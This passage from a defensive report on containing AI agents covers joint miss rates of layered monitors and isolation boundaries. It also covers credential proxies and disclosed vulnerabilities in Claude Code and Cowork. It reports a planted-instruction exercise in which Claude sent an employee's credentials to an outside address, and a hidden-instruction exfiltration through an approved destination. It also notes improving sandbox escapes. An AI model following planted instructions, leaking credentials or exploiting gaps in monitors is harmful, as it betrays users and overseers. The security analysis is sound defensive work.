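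Anthropic calls its model-level defences strong and relies on them more where it cannot restrict the environment, but it concludes that they are not enough on their own. Microsoft took a similar position in November 2025, when its security chief, Charlie Bell, recommended both containment and alignment, according to IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'*. Nadella's later essay leaves alignment aside, according to Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire*. The difference in emphasis partly reflects what each company can control. A company that buys access to a model usually cannot retrain it, but it can decide which credentials to give it. The consultancy Cognizant makes this point in *Systems of trust* (2026), where it calls the two approaches complementary but says that only containment gives a company controls it owns.

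### Is unknown the same as bad?

A lack of proof that an agent is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous, and the argument does not show that agents are probably harmful. But containment can be worth its cost even if the agent is probably safe. Suppose the shop's owner is confident that the assistant behaves well in all but 1 task in 10,000. Containment still saves about $999 per task on average, for a cost of $100.

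The objection does change the conclusion when the stakes are low. If containment would prevent only $10,000 of damage, it is worth $1 per task at the same level of confidence, and the owner should not pay $100 for it. Not knowing whether an agent is trustworthy justifies containment only where the possible damage is large compared with the cost of preventing it.

### Trust by degrees

Companies can trust agents partially, as people usually trust each other. *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes new Microsoft tools that can let an agent continue to read data while stopping it from writing, or require a person's approval for important actions. If the risk rises further, the tools can isolate the agent or shut it down. Permissions can also shrink or expire when a task ends. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database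 much more widely than one that can change live data.

A track record can justify more access, and the decision rule gives a rough idea of how much. After n clean tasks, the estimated chance of failure on the next one is 1/(n + 2), so if containment costs c per task, leaving it out is reasonable when it would prevent less than c × (n + 2) of damage in a failure. At $100 per task, that limit is about $1 million after 10,000 clean tasks.

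A track record has the same limits as a set of tests, so correcting ten thousand spelling mistakes is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a payment system. Grading trust changes how tightly the company should contain the agent at a given time, but not the reason for containing it. Even an agent with exactly the right permissions can come across a malicious instruction in a document, as Help Net Security points out.

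### Agents need access to be useful

An agent with no access would be safe but nearly useless. Anthropic's claude.ai, for example, runs code in a temporary environment on the company's own servers, without access to the user's files. This minimizes the damage Claude could do, but it also severely limits the work Claude can do there.

This objection narrows the conclusion. Where the task requires the dangerous access, as when an agent's job is to delete old customer records, D and d are nearly equal and the benefit p × (D − d) is close to zero. The owner then has to rely on another layer or decide whether the task is worth the remaining risk. The owner should therefore treat the agent as untrusted with everything its task does not require, and acknowledge that it is trusted, in the engineering sense, with the rest. It also makes sense to divide the work so that no single agent needs much dangerous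 access.

### Employees are not verified either

The comparison with employees supports treating agents as untrusted. Companies give employees access to valuable systems without proof that they will behave well, but they also limit permissions, keep records and require second signatures. Cognizant notes that insider-risk programmes exist because anyone with access and autonomy can cause harm, not because companies presume their staff to be hostile. In Anthropic's exercise with the planted setup instructions, the company thought that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. The remaining disagreement is about how strict to be with agents.

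There are reasons to be stricter with agents than with employees. An employee who steals data risks dismissal and prosecution, but the security vendor Pillar Security notes in *the new insider* that a company cannot fire or frighten an agent. It adds that agents tend to believe what they read. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, and a planted instruction that works on one copy will probably work on many others. However, some controls are easier to apply to agents, such as recording every action and revoking permissions after each task, because employees treated this way would soon start to leave.

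## How much protection do several layers add?

As the Swiss cheese model illustrates, a second layer helps only if it catches some of what the first misses. Suppose two monitors check every action the shop's coding assistant proposes, either can block it, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. Nothing harmful gets through if they never miss the same action, but if they always miss the same ones, 10% gets through and the second monitor is useless. The shop's owner cannot tell from the separate miss rates which case is closer to the truth.

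### Multiplying miss rates

A harmful action gets past two layers only if both of them miss it. If the first layer's miss rate is p₁, the chance of this is p₁ multiplied by the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses. When the misses are independent, the second layer does no better or worse on those actions than on any others, so that share is just its ordinary miss rate, p₂. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, is then p₁ × p₂. For n independent layers it is

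p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together let through one in 1,000, and six would let through one in a million. It takes about 3 million trials without a miss to show directly that a system lets through fewer than one in a million, but a few hundred trials are enough to measure a 10% miss rate. If the layers are independent, a developer could therefore test each of the six separately and multiply their miss rates.

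How much protection several layers add depends on whether they miss the same harmful actions. Layers that miss 10%, 20% and 30% of harmful actions together let through 0.6% if their misses are independent. If the misses overlap as much as possible, everything that gets past the most accurate layer also gets past the others, so the three together let through 10%, the same as that layer alone. In both cases, the owner has to deal with the false alarms of all three.

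### Why separate safeguards fail together

Safeguards with no parts in common can still fail together, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose that 10% of harmful actions are hard to recognise. Each of the shop's monitors misses 70% of the hard ones but only 1 in 30 of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. Even if the monitors' misses are independent within each group, together they let through

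0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × (1/30)² = 5%,

which is five times the 1% that multiplication predicts. The owner would need seven such monitors to get below 1%.

The general formula comes from work that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the chances that the two layers miss a particular case x, and suppose that the misses are independent once the case is fixed. Then

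joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂).

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if every case is equally hard for one of the layers, which is unlikely.

Knight and Leveson looked for this effect in a 1986 experiment on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Some engineers had hoped this method would make software reliable, and it works very well if the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that 27 programmers at two universities, without communicating with each other, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the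 same inputs far more often than independence would allow, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller modelled versions that come from deliberately different methods. A case that is hard for one method may be easy for another, which can make the covariance negative. Suppose that 10% of harmful actions are hard for the shop's first monitor, and a different 10% are hard for the second. With the same miss rates as before, the two monitors together let through only about 0.56%, which is less than independent layers would. To achieve this in practice, designers have to know which cases are hard for which methods.

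### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many safeguards for agents are language models, so it matters whether different models fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions of the program, of which 48 passed the initial tests. In the main run of a million inputs, two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

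Many versions made the same geometry mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language or the agent system often made no difference, and many pairs of versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad version accounted for more than half of the single-version failures, and a majority can easily outvote one bad member. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most versions in the group share.

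Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five programs from a mix of models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell below 30% when all five programs came from the same model.

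Models' errors also overlap when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even after accounting for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. Its measure of overlap removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

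This trend concerns the share of errors that monitors have in common, which can rise even as they make fewer errors. Suppose that two older monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions and 8% get past both, while two newer ones each miss 5% and 3% get past both. The newer pair is safer, but its second monitor stops only 40% of the harmful actions that the first misses, compared with 60% for the older pair, so adding it provides less extra protection.

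Errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions on 568 questions by three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Asking all three models was therefore only slightly more informative than asking one.

When three monitors vote, a harmful action gets through if two of them miss it. All three have to miss it if they are layered so that any one can block the action. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives figures for both arrangements. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is encouraging for layered safeguards, but all 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6%, far more than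 independent errors would produce. Even if each model had got half of its answers wrong, independent errors would have made all 15 wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

### Yang's test of safeguards for agents

Exam questions and programming problems are only indirect evidence about safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), an October preprint, measured the overlap for safeguards that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The test used 1,119 labelled actions from three collections, including 560 harmful enough that a safeguard should block them.

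One of the safeguards was a rule layer, which compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns without using a model. The other four were model judges, which are language models that decide whether a proposed action is acceptable. Three were Claude models from Anthropic and one came from OpenAI. Each safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The figures below count an action sent for review as caught.

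The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions. Both missed 1.3%, or 7 out of 560. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions.

Both pairs include the same judge, which missed 59 harmful actions on its own. The rule layer also missed 7 of those 59, or 12%, which is close to its miss rate on harmful actions in general. The second judge missed 29 of them, or 49%, nearly five times its general miss rate of 10.5%.

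| | Rule layer and a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Observed joint miss rate | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Correlation coefficient φ | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The last two rows measure the overlap in different ways. The correlation coefficient φ (phi) compares the observed joint miss rate, P, with the product of the separate rates, and then rescales the difference:

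φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

φ is 0 if the two layers' misses are independent, positive if they coincide more often than chance would predict, and negative if they coincide less often. It reaches 1 only if both layers miss exactly the same actions. This makes φ hard to interpret when one layer misses many more actions than the other, because it then stays below 1 even if the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses.

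Yang's own measure gives the number of independent layers that would provide the same protection. Let g be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁ × p₂). A set of n independent layers that each miss a share g of harmful actions would let through gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

n = ln P / ln g.

For the rule layer and the judge, g is about 0.119, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1. For the two judges, n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer.

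This number can also mislead when the miss rates differ a lot. A layer that misses 10% of harmful actions and one that misses 86% score about 1.87 together even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each pair next to the actual one. For the two pairs in the table, the lowest values are 1.06 and 1.00, so unequal miss rates don't explain the difference between the pairs' actual values.

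Reliability engineers usually describe the same problem with the beta factor, the probability that whatever caused one component to fail also disables its backups. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a shared power supply, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, and adding a third pump on the same supply hardly helps. For the two judges, the beta factor would be a little under a half.

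The judges' errors may overlap because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise, or because language models share a weakness. Yang could not separate these explanations. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how the analysis measured it. The rest does not prove that the models share a weakness.

### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

The second judge missed fewer harmful actions than the rule layer but added less protection to the first judge, so a company that chose its second layer by accuracy would have picked the wrong one here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task in 1,000 involves a harmful action that would cost the shop $100,000. The expected loss per task is about $10.50 with the first judge alone, about $5.20 with both judges, and about $1.30 with the first judge and the rule layer. Someone who assumed that the two judges'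 misses were independent would expect the second judge to save over $9 per task, but it saves only a little over $5.

Yang also compared adding the rule layer to three judges with adding the remaining judge. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed but the added safeguard caught. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 31 such actions and the remaining judge caught 21. When actions sent for review counted as missed, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22.

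Improving a layer can also leave the whole system no safer. Adding a set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. But the larger rule layer caught no more of the actions that three judges had missed, because the judges already caught the actions the new rules covered. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught a few that three judges had missed.

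Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang later tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the collections. Each pair of DeepSeek and another judge was worth between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, about the same as two judges from a single company. When reviews counted as misses, all four of the original judges together were worth 1.65 layers, less than the rule layer combined with any one of them.

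### How far the figures apply

The results probably overstate how well the rule layer works. The test actions came from the project that built it, and Yang also wrote that project's technical reports. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added missing rules after testing them on another. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these two collections. In the third, which covers areas the rules were not designed for, such as cloud services and databases, it missed 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions that a judge missed, even if the two layers' misses were independent.

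Yang therefore also tested the safeguards on 558 risky commands that another research team had collected. Every safeguard missed most of them. The rule layer and a judge still overlapped less than two judges did, but were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The estimate also rests on only 7 joint misses out of 560, so the true joint miss rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang found no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but a formal test failed to show that they were close to independent, so they may still be correlated.

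Some of the results depend on whether an action that a safeguard sends to a person for review counts as caught or missed. The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The right figure depends on whether someone is available to review them. The scoring choice changed five of the study's conclusions, but not the main one. With either scoring, a rule layer and a judge together were worth about 1.8 to 2.1 layers, and two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.6.

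Results also varied with the model version. For 50 of the 112 batches of actions intended for Claude Opus 5, the service supplied an older version instead, usually recording the switch only in a log. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of all three Claude models. Individual miss rates changed considerably. One judge had missed 95 harmful actions, and the earlier version that replaced it missed 21. But the contrast between the two kinds of pair remained, which suggests that it is more stable than any one judge's accuracy.

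Nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards, and attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed tests suggest. A determined attacker could therefore get past the two layers more often than the 1.3% miss rate measured in these collections.

To check a set of layers, developers need to test it as a whole, as Yang recommends, and count the harmful actions that get past every layer. Even if at least one layer had stopped each of the 560 harmful actions, the 3/n upper bound on the joint miss rate for such actions would still be about 0.5%. A developer who multiplies six separate results to claim a miss rate of one in a million is assuming that the layers fail independently, which would take millions of trials to confirm.

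### What makes layers different

Layers are less likely to fail together if they use different mechanisms, receive different information, come from different builders and act at different points.

The evidence is strongest for layers that use different mechanisms. A pattern matcher and a language model process the same text in very different ways, so one may easily catch an action that the other misses. Yang tested only these two mechanisms, but Ghanem expects program analysis tools and mathematical proofs to help in a similar way, for the kinds of fault they cover. For example, the validity of a proof that a program never writes outside its own folder doesn't depend on whether the code looks harmless to a model. But the proof doesn't protect against faults that the specification omits.

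Even two very different mechanisms will fail together if both depend on the same false information. If the shop's assistant describes a file as a temporary copy when it is the only copy, a rule and a judge that both rely on that description may let the assistant delete the file. A layer that looks up the file in the backup system could catch the mistake. Ghanem points out that a human reviewer who reads a model's verdict before forming an opinion is likewise no longer an independent check on that model.

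Layers built by different companies may make different mistakes, but a different company name is weak evidence that they will. Ghanem notes that two organisations can have separate staff, management and finances and still license the same model, and that rival companies may train their models on much of the same public data. Alignment techniques may also share weaknesses. Having separate people write the rules and the judge's instructions is still useful, because one person who overlooks a threat will probably leave it out of both.

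Layers that act at different points can differ the most, because some of them work without recognising a harmful action. For example, an egress control can block a transfer of customer records that every judge has approved, and a backup can undo damage that neither the judges nor the egress control prevented. These layers can still share a cause of failure, such as an administrator's password that would let the assistant change the egress control's list of addresses and delete the backup.

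## How is an untrusted agent contained?

Containment depends on the boundary around the agent and on what the agent's owner deliberately lets through. The boundaries mostly come from older software, and engineers have tested them for years. The openings, such as a shared folder, an approved website or a password, are usually specific to the agent, and they caused most of the failures Anthropic has described.

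### Five kinds of boundary

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to files, memory and network connections. To open a file, for example, a program makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a fault in the code behind any of them may let a program do something the kernel should have refused. Isolation techniques differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the contained program can reach.

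An operating-system sandbox is the lightest form of containment. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the user's machine, and the kernel refuses any action that breaks the rules attached to them. macOS has Seatbelt, Windows has AppContainer, and many Linux developers use Bubblewrap. Such a sandbox starts almost instantly, but it can expose a file that somebody forgot to exclude.

A container gives a program its own folders, list of running programs and network settings. In a container, the online shop's coding assistant would see the shop's code but not the developer's email, unless somebody connected the email folder too. The program still uses the host's kernel. On Linux, Bubblewrap and containers rely on the same kernel features, so a carefully written sandbox can be stronger than a carelessly configured container. Coding agents often need to start their own containers through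 a background service that normally has wide powers over the host. *Why MicroVMs* explains that Docker, which makes the best-known container software, gives each agent a private copy of this service inside a virtual machine.

gVisor, open-source software from Google, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, or "in user space". It handles most of the contained program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An agent would usually need one fault in gVisor and another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. Programmers wrote the two separately and in different languages, so the same mistake is unlikely to be in both. The disadvantages are that programs which open many files run more slowly, and some software does not run at all.

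A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine between virtual machines, with help from the processor. An agent that exploits a fault in that kernel controls only its own virtual machine. To reach the host, it needs a second fault, in the hypervisor or a simulated device. Unikraft, which sells virtual machine technology, calls this "the strongest commodity isolation we have" in *The mighty microVM*. A micro-VM has the same boundary but far fewer simulated devices, so it starts faster, uses less memory and has less code in which to find a fault.

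A separate physical machine shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the user's computer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a service runs each agent on a disposable "Cloud PC". A Cloud PC is a virtual machine, so this separates the agent from the user's computer but not from the other machines on Microsoft's servers.

| Boundary | What the agent still shares | What a fault there could expose |
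|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel, and any files the rules leave visible | The whole machine |
| Container | The host's kernel | The machine and every other container on it |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, and a small part of the host's kernel | The same, but usually only if both have a fault |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and the hardware | The host and its other virtual machines |
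| Separate machine | The network, user accounts and administrators' tools | Whatever those connections reach |

### Why files and the network both need limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) explains that a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. If the shop's assistant can contact any website, it can send out anything it can read. If it can change any file, it can alter a program that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, where the network limits do not apply.

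In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent's commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested website against a list of approved ones, prompts the user about any new ones, and forwards the allowed requests. The agent cannot change the list because it cannot access the proxy's files. The same limits apply to any programs the commands start.

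NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a July 2026 post by the company's red team (people who attack systems to find weaknesses), confirms that file limits matter even for agents that cannot run commands, because another program may later execute a file the agent wrote. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system confine the agent's writes to a workspace from which nothing executes. A coding assistant can't fully follow this advice, since its job is to write code that somebody will run. The shop could restrict the assistant's code to running inside the sandbox until a person has reviewed it.

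### Keeping credentials out of reach

An egress control cannot fully protect a credential inside the sandbox. In NVIDIA's testing, the control stopped testers from sending credentials out over the network, but the agent could still read several and revealed them in its chat replies. Simply blocking those replies is not an option because the user needs them.

Developers often put credentials in environment variables, which are settings a program keeps in memory, to avoid writing them to disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment. But an agent that can run commands there can also read the variables.

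Claude Code on the web, a version that runs on Anthropic's servers, lets an agent use a credential without holding it. Suppose the shop's assistant wants to save its changes to GitHub, a service that stores code:

1. A program inside the sandbox sends the changes to a proxy, along with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the changes are going to the branch (the separate copy of the code) that the user chose.
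3. The proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

A compromised assistant could still save bad code to the permitted branch, but it could not steal the real token or touch the user's other projects.

Sometimes the agent has to hold a credential itself. NVIDIA advises giving it a short-lived token with narrow permissions and revoking the token when the task ends. In a typical system, a separate service keeps the permanent key. It issues a token that states what the holder may do and when the token expires, and signs it so that nobody can alter those terms undetected. The database then checks the signature, permissions and expiry time on every request. A signed token otherwise remains valid until it expires, so to support revocation the database must also check a list of cancelled tokens or query the service that issued it.

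For example, a shop's assistant that needs to look up orders could have a token that only lets it read the orders table, and only for 15 minutes. A thief who stole the token could not change anything or read any other table. If the shop used a key that it replaced once a year, a key stolen on a random day would work for another six months on average unless somebody noticed the theft. The narrow permissions probably matter more than the time limit, since a program can copy an entire table in seconds.

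### claude.ai: a temporary container

Anthropic's May 2026 post describes a different form of containment for each of its three main agent products. If a user asks claude.ai to analyse a spreadsheet, Claude writes code and runs it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for that session.

With this design, Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers from accessing each other's data. Most of its security work before the launch was therefore conventional, such as configuring the network and requiring authentication between internal services.

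### Claude Code: a sandbox on the developer's machine

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but made it ask the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were approving requests without much attention, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Inside the sandbox, the agent can write to the project folder without asking but has no network access by default.

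The agent can still read most other files on the machine, which can include cloud credentials, unless the user blocks them. The network limit then has to stop those credentials from being sent out. In the February 2026 exercise with the planted setup instructions, Claude sent the employee's credentials to the outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. A sandbox that requires approval for new websites would have interrupted this, but an employee who trusted the instructions might well have approved the request.

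Another weakness in the design is that a program outside the sandbox decides, for each command, whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click could get this program to run a command without the sandbox.

### Claude Cowork: a virtual machine

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. Anthropic did not think Cowork's typical user could judge whether a technical command was safe, so it put the agent in a virtual machine, a boundary that does not depend on the user's approval. The virtual machine runs on the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft provide with their operating systems.

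The virtual machine can access only a folder of Claude's settings and the workspace folder that the user selects. Users can make the workspace read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store. Each session receives a token with reduced permissions, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still apply if the agent took full control of the virtual machine.

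Anthropic's general rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. This makes sense for office workers but is a less convincing reason to give developers weaker isolation. Developers can read commands but do not always do so, and their machines often hold credentials for important systems. A better reason for Claude Code's weaker isolation is probably that a developer's agent needs more access to be useful.

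At first, the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the actions it proposes. No program outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and left the agent's code running inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails and help the user fix it.

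Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections the code can use. However, the loop now handles the model's output outside the virtual machine, so a fault in the loop could affect the user's computer directly.

Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that link the agent to other software, such as a database. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, they tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some could not work at all. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

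### The weaknesses that Anthropic disclosed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder, but it read the project's settings before it asked, and those settings could include commands that run automatically. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to look at it could have run the stranger's commands.

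Anthropic fixed this by waiting for the user's answer before reading the settings. It advises other developers to treat everything that happens when a project opens like a request from the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already requires checks during start-up as well as normal operation.

The second weakness was in Cowork's egress control. Its list of approved destinations included Anthropic's online service, which Cowork needs to work but which customers can also use to store files. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload the user's other files to somebody else's Anthropic account. The egress control allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

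Anthropic now recommends thinking of each entry on the list as a grant of abilities, because the agent can use every function at that address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. For example, if the shop's assistant is allowed to contact a code-hosting site to download a library, it may also be able to publish the shop's code there. A safer rule would permit downloads from that site and nothing else.

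Cowork's new proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy. NVIDIA recommends enforcing network limits with controls that the agent cannot access.

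The third problem was that the isolation containing the agent also blocked companies' own security monitoring. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks each computer for signs of an attack, but it could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of what happened, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

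IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that Microsoft's security software can record the programs, files and network connections inside the Linux containers that Windows now supports. A boundary therefore need not hide everything that happens inside it. A company that chooses a stronger boundary without such a feature may be giving up monitoring for better isolation.

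### Did the custom parts fail because they were custom?

Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of components they build themselves. In its experience, the hypervisors, gVisor and Linux's system call filter all held, while the software it had written around them failed. Anthropic had already focused its reviews on its own newer components for this reason before it launched claude.ai.

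The evidence comes from a handful of incidents at one company, and the file upload does not fit the explanation very well. The egress control allowed traffic to an approved address, as its designers intended. A standard filter with the same list of approved addresses would also have let the files through. The mistake was in the rule, and companies have to write their own rules whichever software they use.

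Long-established components also have faults. In 2015, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike found a fault in the code for a simulated floppy-disk drive that could let a program break out of its virtual machine. The fault had been there since 2004. Years of attacks make such faults rarer but do not eliminate them. Microsoft is adding micro-VMs to Windows partly because research suggests that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

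Anthropic's advice is still sensible, because a company that writes its own hypervisor will almost certainly do worse than one that uses an established product. But Anthropic's own incidents suggest that companies should pay at least as much attention to the rules and connections they add to a standard component. Companies have to test these additions themselves, since nobody else has the same ones.

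### Four recurring faults

NVIDIA's red team spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The vulnerable agents usually had the same four faults, whatever software they used.

The most common fault was a lack of control over who could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but accepted instructions from anyone with access to the internal network. A colleague could therefore use the agent to do something that only its owner had permission to do, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. The other faults were tools that let the agent run any command, missing egress controls, and credentials that the agent could read.

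Many of the agents that NVIDIA tested had no egress control, which is a more basic problem than the mistake in the rules of Anthropic's control. Even an imperfect control seems to help. Where an agent had strict network limits, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

NVIDIA also found that these attacks often succeeded despite written instructions to the model or a second model that judged its actions. NVIDIA recommends controls outside the model as the first line of defence.

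### Containment in Windows

Microsoft is building such controls into Windows so that developers need not write their own. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) described a separate account for the agent and a workspace with its own desktop. A broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*.

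With Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and MXC enforces this policy with a suitable container. The agent cannot change the policy. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes an agent that updates a website. The agent can edit the site's code and read the live server's settings but cannot change those settings, even if that would be the fastest way to finish the task.

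MXC offers four types of container:

- **Process containers** are the lightest and suit coding agents. They use AppContainer on Windows, and on macOS and Linux they use the same tools as Claude Code's sandbox.
- **Session containers** give the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard. This also lets a company distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.
- **Linux containers** let agents use Linux development tools on a Windows machine.
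- **Micro-VMs** are for the riskiest work, and were still experimental at the October release.

It is often hard to know in advance which permissions an agent needs. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes two modes that help, though both produce reports only for process containers on Windows. One blocks everything outside the policy and records each refusal. The other records the same actions but lets them happen, so it adds no containment. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent needed each recorded action, because a policy that permits everything the agent tried to do would not enforce least privilege.

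The table compares NVIDIA's four faults with what MXC provides.

| Fault | NVIDIA's advice | What MXC provides |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people can use the agent | Admit only named users, and give the agent no more permissions than the person using it | Little, because the policy covers what the agent can reach, not who instructs it |
| The agent can run any command | Avoid command-line tools, or isolate them | Containers that limit what a command can affect |
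| There is no egress control | Block all destinations except the few that the task needs | Network destinations in the policy |
| The agent can read credentials | Keep them in a separate secrets manager, and issue short-lived tokens | File limits that can hide stored credentials, but developers still need a service that issues tokens |

It is less clear how well these containers would withstand a determined attack. Origin, which examined the code of the earlier preview, quotes Microsoft's warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, an independent note on the preview, adds that Microsoft described the default policies as "overly permissive", and that programs on macOS and Linux could ignore the network proxy. According to Microsoft's project page, the preview could not yet filter traffic by destination on Windows.

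Microsoft may have fixed these problems before the October release, since the announcement lists network destinations among the things a policy can control. A company should check whether they are fixed for the type of container it plans to use. The programmer Simon Willison often complains that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic's post as an exception. Microsoft has published MXC's code, so outside researchers can at least examine how it works.

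## What should decide whether an action goes ahead: the model, fixed rules or a person?

A contained agent still has some access, and may use it in harmful ways. Suppose the shop's coding assistant is fixing the checkout page and proposes to upload the payment error log to an outside file-sharing site. The payment provider's support team may have asked for the log. But the log contains customers' addresses, and an instruction planted on a web page may have prompted the proposal. A model, a fixed rule or a person could decide whether the upload goes ahead, and each decision would be based on different information.

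### Training the agent to decide well

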